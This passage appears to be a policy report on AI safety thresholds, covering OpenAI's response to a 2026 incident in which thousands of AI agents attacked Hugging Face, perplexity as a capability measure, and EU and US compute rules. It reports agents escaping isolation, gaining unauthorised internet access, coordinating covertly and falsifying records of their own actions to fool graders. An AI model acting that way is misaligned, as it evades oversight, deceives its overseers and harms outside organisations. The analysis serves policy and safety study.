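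A High classification should have offered some protection, because version 2 requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before OpenAI deploys a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI had also recognised in 2025 that a model with such skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might get around isolation and monitoring, and so weaken the company's control over every other risk. But the framework does not make clear whether running tens of thousands of agents in a test counts as a deployment. OpenAI gave these agents weaker safeguards than its public products have because it was testing what the models could do.

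In this case the harm occurred during testing, which is a problem for any threshold that depends on a test result. The developer tests a model first and then adds the safeguards required at its score, and this works only if the testing itself is safe.

Testing a single agent would have given a partial warning. Given an impossible task, the agent might have shown how persistently the model looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI later analysed a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1 and found that, as training went on, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information without permission. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using an earlier message board and unauthorised internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

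However, evaluators could not have predicted the message board from a good score on ExploitGym, because an isolated agent has no other agents to communicate with. To observe that behaviour safely, they would have to run many agents at once in a well-contained copy of the real environment and give the agents some way to find each other.

They would also have to test the software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. A model's setup can therefore change its behavior as well as its performance, which varied with the setup on ARC-AGI-3.

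### A failure of security or a warning

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that this and similar incidents are "primarily a security story". They also mention cases in which OpenAI's agents communicated through an old wiki or attacked a software repository. They think OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that existing control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and believe companies would achieve more by spending additional money on controlling agents than on trying to give them better goals.

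Kapoor and Narayanan do not think controlling agents is a solved problem, though. They think more capable agents will need better methods, and companies will need to change how they work so that people use those methods. They also admit that they had paid too little attention to the risks of development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

OpenAI's findings mostly support them. It already monitored the written reasoning of agents in many of its training runs, and of most of the coding agents its staff used, but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so this is weaker evidence than it appears.

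*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the outside investigators, takes a darker view, calling the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful because the misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. However, the agents were at least beginning to learn to hide them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents they examined had falsified some of the records of their own actions. The falsifications they noticed were small and obvious tests, intended to fool the grader rather than people.

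Better security has an advantage over a capability threshold in a case like this because no one has to estimate beforehand what the agents could achieve together. Cutting off a test environment from the internet can stop one agent or a thousand. But strict isolation and constant monitoring are expensive, so a company still needs a rule for deciding where to apply them.

### The 2026 pauses and review stages

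OpenAI's first set of new rules used a model's ability to decide when monitoring was required. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during testing or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a very serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

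The rule would have covered the July test. But it still applies to one model at a time, so a large group of agents running on a model slightly weaker than Sol would fall outside it.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and the possibility that Astra was Critical. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security. Version 2 would have required OpenAI to halt Astra's development if it had determined that the model was Critical and had not yet specified adequate safeguards, but the company had said only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. As at Anthropic, uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold led to precautions.

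A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. This containment failure, rather than a test score, prompted the pause. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

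On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration for now, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

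The November post describes a process in which a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release to the public. The research stage has its own safeguards, so strong protections now apply before a model approaches deployment. This fills the gap that the July test exposed. Each review still concerns a particular model, so how well the process deals with groups of agents will depend on whether reviewers ask how many copies will run, what they can access and whether they can communicate.

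### Perplexity as a shared threshold

Pausing puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors keep going. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. Developers would use several tests and a measure called perplexity to decide when a model had reached a threshold.

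Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training it to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques put that intelligence to use. Perplexity measures how good the predictions are.

To calculate it, evaluators take a fixed text that is divided into *N* tokens. At each position *i*, the model assigns a probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

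log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where *n* = *N*

A lower number means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that Pachocki released. The last column below converts them into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens.

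| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Future models that OpenAI expects to have further transformative abilities | About 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

These small differences multiply over a long text. On the same assumptions, the model at 0.76 would assign a typical 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

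Perplexity has advantages as a threshold. If evaluators always use the same text, they can compare every model on one fixed scale, so many small improvements in prediction add up instead of being hidden by a changing baseline. Perplexity also reflects better training methods, which a FLOP count misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for tracking progress. He quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

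But the measurement applies to the base model, before the later training that turns it into an assistant or an agent. Pachocki himself notes that reasoning in writing can help a model solve much harder problems without lowering its perplexity. Reinforcement learning can also change what a model does without improving its base model's score. OpenAI traces some of the behaviour behind the July attack to that later training.

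Perplexity is calculated only from the probabilities that one model assigns to a fixed text. Giving the model a web browser, running 1,200 copies of it or letting those copies exchange messages does not change these probabilities. The group that attacked Hugging Face therefore had the same perplexity as a single idle copy of its main model. The perplexity of GPT-6 Astra's base model is likewise the same whichever setup the finished model uses on ARC-AGI-3.

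Comparing different companies' models is also harder than comparing OpenAI's own. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that perplexity depends on the choice of text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Developers could solve much of this by agreeing on a text and averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would have to keep the text secret, because a model trained on it would get an artificially good score. It is harder to answer O'Shei's other objection, that how well a model predicts text does not show what an agent will do with access to other systems. He would therefore test agents on whole tasks in isolated environments.

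OpenAI's proposal allows for such tests, since perplexity would only help determine when a developer must stop and prove that its safeguards work. The company has not yet set the first threshold or explained how a developer would pass the monitoring check. If that check covers only one agent's reasoning, a group like the one in July could still go unnoticed. Developers would also have to show that they can follow what thousands of agents tell each other.

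## The EU AI Act's compute threshold and the rule for modified models

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal threshold based on training compute. The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A developer must keep a running total of compute as it improves its own model, but the rules are much weaker when other firms improve the model or combine several models in one product.

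### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

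Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model (usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

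A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts.

A developer can challenge the presumption by submitting evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, because the classification depends on what the model can do.

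The baseline for this exception moves, because the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. A model that was near the frontier last year could drop out of the category while remaining just as useful to an attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem by using fixed baselines, the online resources of 2023 and the tools of 2021 respectively. The fixed figure of 10^25 reduces this problem, since a developer above it has to prove that its model deserves an exception.

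The Commission can also designate models that fall below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include a model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months. This power could help with a small model that turned out to be dangerous with the right scaffold, but the Commission designates general-purpose models one at a time, and Article 51 contains no procedure for designating a group.

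### Which compute counts

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the initial training run. The Commission instead counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before deployment, with some exceptions.

| Use of compute | Does it count towards the model's total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
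| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training the parent model used for distillation | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

Developers can estimate the training compute of many language models by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 13.3 trillion tokens comes to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold of 10^25. GPT-OSS-20b, one of the models AISLE tested, has 3.6 billion parameters active at a time and would need roughly 460 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

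The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer cannot reset the count by releasing an update under a new name. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the initial run and then makes three updates of 5 × 10^23 FLOP each. No update is large, but the third brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25 and triggers the presumption. A new pre-training run starts a new count. Anthropic's current trigger for extra analysis does not keep a running total from a fixed baseline.

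Compute spent while people use the model does not count towards the total. A developer that merges the weights of two models has to add their training compute together, but a developer that keeps the models separate and lets them exchange messages does not, even if the pair can do more than the merged model could.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of the new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Otherwise, thousands of firms that fine-tune existing models would face the same paperwork, even though most of them change very little.

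The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. It chose a relative figure because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute, so a fixed figure would treat similar modifications differently. Few modifications are likely to meet the criterion now, and the Commission describes it as mainly forward-looking.

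A modifier that meets this threshold takes on the Article 53 duties, but only for its own changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and fulfil the Article 55 duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effect of smaller ones.

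### Four firms that each add 30 percent

Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. Four unrelated firms then improve it in turn, each starting with the previous version and adding 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 30 percent of the original model's training compute.

| Firm | Addition compared with the first model | Addition compared with the version the firm received | Cumulative compute afterwards |
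|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 30% | 23% | 1.28 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 30% | 19% | 1.52 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 30% | 16% | 1.76 × 10^25 |

The Commission compares a modification with "the original model", but its guidelines do not specify whether this means the first model in a chain or the version a firm received. None of the four firms exceeds a third on either reading. The guidelines also do not address whether successive modifications by different firms should be added up. Together, the four firms have added 120 percent of the first model's compute, yet none of them has become a provider on the indicative criterion. A single firm that made the first two additions would have added 60 percent and become a provider.

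The example has a second gap. The first firm takes the total past 10^25, because the compute used to train the inherited weights counts. The modified model should then be presumed to pose systemic risk, but Article 55 places its duties on a provider. The first firm is not a provider under the one-third criterion, and the model that the original developer put on the market was below the threshold. It is unclear who, if anyone, has to assess the modified model.

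If the original model had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, its developer would already have the Article 55 duties and would have to consider how others might modify it. The four firms would still have no duties under the criterion. The developer might foresee one modification of 30 percent, but it could hardly predict the combined result of four modifications by firms it may never have heard of.

The Commission has some room to deal with such a case. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether a modification makes a significant difference. The Commission could argue that the first firm's modification did, since it took the model over the threshold. This would be harder to argue for the fourth firm, whose change might be modest compared with the model it received. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation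 of the Act, so the Act might still cover a chain of modifications that the guidelines miss.

The rule is stricter for a firm that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute. If the original carried no systemic risk, such a firm becomes a provider once it uses more than a third of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative minimum for a general-purpose model. The first firm in the example used about 72 times that threshold, so it would become a provider only if it couldn't find out or estimate the original figure. This makes sense as a precaution, but two firms doing identical work could have different duties.

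Chains with steps this large are probably rare. Thirty percent of the original compute would mean training on about four trillion more tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. A long series of small modifications is more likely, and none of the firms making them would meet the one-third criterion. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the high threshold as deliberate, with modifiers becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances. Adding up the compute from every change would bring back the burden on small firms that the Commission wanted to avoid, and each firm would need reliable records from all the earlier ones.

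### Models and systems

Under the Act, a model is the trained component that companies can integrate into many products, and an AI system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system's risk category depends largely on its intended use, so a program that screens job applicants can be high-risk even if its model is weak. Few of the Act's rules for systems may apply to a very capable assistant.

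The two sets of rules can apply together. A company that puts its own general-purpose model into its own product must meet the duties for the model as well as any for the system. When one company supplies the model and another builds the product, the duties are usually divided between them.

Suppose a company sells a tool that searches software for flaws. The tool connects three models from different developers to a web browser and a program that runs code. Training the models took 4 × 10^24, 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP respectively, and the company doesn't retrain any of them.

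| Party | Duties in this example |
|---|---|
| Each model's developer | The basic duties of Article 53, with some exemptions for open-source models. No Article 55 duties unless the Commission designates its model |
| The company selling the tool | The duties for AI systems, which depend on the tool's intended use. No duties as a model provider |
| The makers of the browser and the code-running program | None as model providers, because they do not supply a model |
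| The customer | Any duties that apply to users of that kind of system |

Training the three models took 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the Commission would not add the figures together because the models remain separate. The rules for general-purpose models therefore do not require anyone to test what the three can do together, and the company that connected them is responsible only for the resulting system. That system probably falls outside the high-risk categories, since finding software flaws is not in itself a listed use.

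Three changes would alter the outcome. If one developer had clearly prohibited anyone from distributing its model in the EU, the company selling the tool would become that model's provider. If the company had merged the three sets of weights into one model, the compute used to produce them would be added together and exceed the threshold, though it is unclear from the guidelines how the one-third criterion applies to a merger that needs almost no new training. If any one of the models had exceeded 10^25, its developer would have had to consider how people were likely to combine it with other software.

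### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, but providers that don't follow it have to show by other means that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. But its signatories agree that their assessments should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, other software that might contain the model, and the computing resources available when people use it. A developer therefore can't meet the standard by testing only a bare chatbot.

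The chapter's testing rules are similar to those in the better company policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them: evaluators must draw out a model's abilities with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and must match both the resources of likely attackers and the way people are expected to use the model. For example, evaluators can change the scaffold, tools, prompts, fine-tuning and inference compute. If attackers could easily run the model in a team, this standard gives evaluators a good reason to test it that way.

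The chapter also lists access to other AI models, and a tendency to collude or fail to coordinate with them, as possible sources of risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would fit this description well. But requiring developers to consider these sources is weaker than requiring a specific test with a thousand communicating agents, and it leaves them a good deal of discretion.

Signatories keep monitoring their models after release. They must update the risk report they give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, if there is reason to think the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. Further training, new tools or more inference compute could each be a reason. Signatories generally also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Because they compare the current model with the case made in the last report, several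 small changes can together require an update even if none would alone.

These requirements address many of the problems with testing a model in isolation, but only for models that the law already treats as carrying systemic risk. None of the three developers in the flaw-finding example would have to follow the chapter. The law uses compute to decide which models need close study, and the provider has to look at tools and other models only during that study.

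### Pressure to change the threshold

Most of the pressure to change the 10^25 threshold has come from the opposite concern, that it covers too many models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warned that the compute threshold might soon stop serving its purpose.

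*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks without a new law, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

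Raising the threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on the most capable models, but it would also leave more models below the threshold, where nobody has to consider how they might work together. Better criteria for designation could offset this, for example by giving more weight to how a model performs with widely available scaffolds. However, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a report about an internal note, lists the review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year and the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission had put aside.

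Neither change appeared in Article 51 as of late November 2026. A law called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended other parts of the Act that summer, but the official version in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still sets the threshold at 10^25. The Commission had not asked for formal technical standards for general-purpose models by October, so the Code remains the main practical guide. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not discuss agents, except to advise developers contesting a classification to describe the model's expected use of tools. The Commission does not appear to have published guidance since then on how the threshold applies to agents or groups of models.

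### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people.

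The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The AI Office has also opened a channel for companies that build on other developers' models to report problems. This could be useful for distributed systems, since those companies are often the first to see how several models behave together.

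The attack on Hugging Face soon raised the question of whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the AI Office asked the companies for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

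The Commission maintains that a provider's duties last from the start of pre-training until the provider retires the model. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as "product legislation" and says there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing.

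Most of the agents in the July attack were copies of the unreleased Internal Model 1, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. If both models came from the same pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines would treat them as stages of one model. If they didn't, the Act might clearly apply only to the Sol copies, a small share of the agents working together. Internal Model 1 might still be covered, because the guidelines also count a model as on the market when a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

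Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told Soares that the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political support. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, was more doubtful about relying on market restrictions, because a provider can respond to an order by saying that it has shut down one model and now uses another. He suggested that regulators specify the safeguards they could require, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Such a limit could apply to every agent in a test environment, regardless of which model it runs on or how much compute was used to train that model.

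## American compute thresholds and the capability they do not count

American rules also use training compute to decide which AI developers have safety duties, but their usual threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. State laws now count the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning toward a model's total. They don't count capability gained from distillation, extra computation during use, or working with other models. On some tasks, extra computation during use may improve performance as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute would.

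### Two early attempts

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Developers of models above the threshold had to report to the federal government on their training, security and safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes.

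Under a separate hardware threshold, anyone with a computing cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total power. That is the rated speed of about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips. At full speed, such a cluster would complete a 10^26-operation training run in less than twelve days.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) points out that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards a model's compute total. The order also didn't address distillation or the compute used to run a model. The Commerce Department could have settled these points in more detailed rules, but President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

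California's Senate Bill 1047 was more detailed. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of over $10 million. A further category, "covered model derivatives", included unmodified copies, copies with less fine-tuning, copies changed in other ways after training, and copies combined with other software.

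This bill came closer than any other American text to covering the systems people build with a model. But it covered derivatives only if they came from a covered model. It would not have covered three models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each, however well they worked together. Pistillo and Villalobos think fine-tuning wouldn't have counted either if the original model was below the threshold.

An earlier draft used a moving threshold. It covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. As algorithms improved, the compute needed to trigger the rule would have fallen automatically. The final bill replaced this with the fixed figure, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations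 or on a system's actual risks.

### The state laws

A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the 10^26 count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Small updates by one developer therefore add up. If the first run takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and each update adds 3 × 10^24, the fourth update takes the model over the threshold.

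New York at first went further on distillation. The version of its RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal news site. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a distilled model could have come under the law with less than a tenth of the compute otherwise required.

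Amendments in March 2026 removed that clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that they also removed annual independent audits and a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law closely follows California's and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, with its main duties beginning in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

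As in the EU, the compute threshold mainly determines which models get closer attention. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must publish a short report when it deploys a frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, including thresholds it sets for dangerous capabilities. Developers also decide how much modification is "substantial", so the law leaves open whether a series of small changes would ever require a new report.

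The state laws discuss combining models with other software mainly when they define catastrophic risk. They exclude harm from such a combination if the frontier model "did not materially contribute to the harm". If a frontier model plans an attack and smaller models carry it out, the frontier model has materially contributed, so its developer has to consider the risk. The definition doesn't apply if smaller models do everything, because it requires an incident involving a frontier model.

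The New York text has another gap when different firms train the same model in turn. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and a second firm adds 3 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 appears to make the result a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold, and neither firm has done so alone. A court might attribute the first firm's compute to the second, since the count includes the original training run. Otherwise the model would have no developer with duties under the law, much like the modified model in the EU example. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

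### Federal rules and proposals

The federal rule in place in late 2026 has no compute threshold. In a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licence.

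A capability test can detect improvements that a compute count misses if the testers use scaffolds and computing budgets like those of real attackers. Because the process is classified, outsiders can't easily check whether they do. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, and it designates one model at a time.

Members of Congress have meanwhile returned to a compute threshold of 10^26. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill introduced in July 2026, would count the original training run and later modifications, much as the state laws do. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found the same threshold in an earlier draft by two of the bill's sponsors and in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

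The FRONTIER Act's treatment of modifications is more useful for composition. A significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, could count as a "substantial modification" if it requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Connecting a model to powerful tools might qualify even though it involves no training. The definition is somewhat circular, and the Commerce Department would have to write criteria for it. The definition also wouldn't cover an outside company that connects several models below the threshold.

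The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would also cover some cases that state laws miss. New York will require developers to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the FRONTIER Act would require a report even if no one is hurt. The agents' attack on Hugging Face would probably have met the federal definition, assuming their model was above the threshold. It would have met New York's definition only on other grounds, such as deception of the developer that materially increased catastrophic risk.

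The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that month that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Later fine-tuning | Distillation | Combination with other software |
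|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Unclear | Not addressed | Not added to the total |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Covered only if the original model was | Possibly covered if it started from a covered model | Covered if it included a covered model |
| SB 53, California | In force | Counts | Teacher's compute not included | Not added to the total |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect in January 2027 | Counts | Specific clause removed | Not added to the total |
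| June 2026 executive order | In force, voluntary | No compute count | No compute count | No compute count |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Counts | Teacher's compute not included | Not added to the total, but a new feature may require an assessment |

### Gains from training that builds on earlier models

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much capability four techniques can add without a matching increase in the official compute count. Three of the techniques (fine-tuning, model reuse and model expansion) build on earlier training, and the fourth uses more computation when the model runs.

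For fine-tuning, they propose a cut-off at 15 percent of the original model's training compute, whether the developer adds it all at once or in instalments. They derive this from the Chinchilla study, a set of experiments from 2022 on how a language model's loss falls as training compute rises. In their simplified version, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The loss varied randomly by about 1 percent, so they look for an improvement of 2 percent, which is unlikely to be chance:

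required compute ÷ original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs about 14.4 percent more compute to produce a clearly detectable improvement, and they round this up to 15.

This is the smallest reliably detectable change in a general measure of prediction, which may differ from the smallest change that matters for safety. The same paper mentions a training method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Even a cut-off of 15 percent, less than half of the EU's one-third figure for modifiers, would miss this method.

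The reason for any cut-off, as Heim and Koessler explained, is that fine-tuning is too common to recount a model's compute every time. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face hosted more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. California avoids much of this problem by counting all of a developer's own fine-tuning but setting the threshold so high that few firms come near it.

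Model reuse means training a new model with help from an old one, as in distillation. Two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, use agents that developers have already trained to speed up the reinforcement learning of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos put the possible saving at up to about 10-fold, but the experiments behind this figure measured different things:

- TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, which is a saving in size and not necessarily in training compute.
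- In one set of distilled language models, the best matched ordinary models with 60 percent less compute, a saving of 2.5-fold.
- Kickstarted agents matched agents trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.
- Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier agent, but only 2 to 5 times less to surpass it.

A 10-fold saving is therefore best treated as an upper estimate, especially when the goal is a model better than its teacher.

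Distillation creates a problem when the teacher is above the threshold and the student is below it. A developer could train a large model, keep it private and sell only the student. The large model would still count under the New York law, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins the training, and large developers must report on the risks of using such models internally. But the developer could sell the student without the report required for a frontier model. A different company that distilled the student from outputs it had bought might have no duties at all.

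In model expansion, a developer adds new parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version. The larger version learns faster than a new model of the same size because part of it is already trained. In the experiments, this saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute, a reduction of 1.25 to 4.2 times. The highest figure is for an image model called DeiT-B. In the same experiment, the savings were about 60 percent for a small GPT-style language model and 39 percent for BERT, another language model. Many of these models had at most a few hundred million parameters, and the savings might be different for models trained with close to 10^26 FLOP.

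### Spending more compute on each answer

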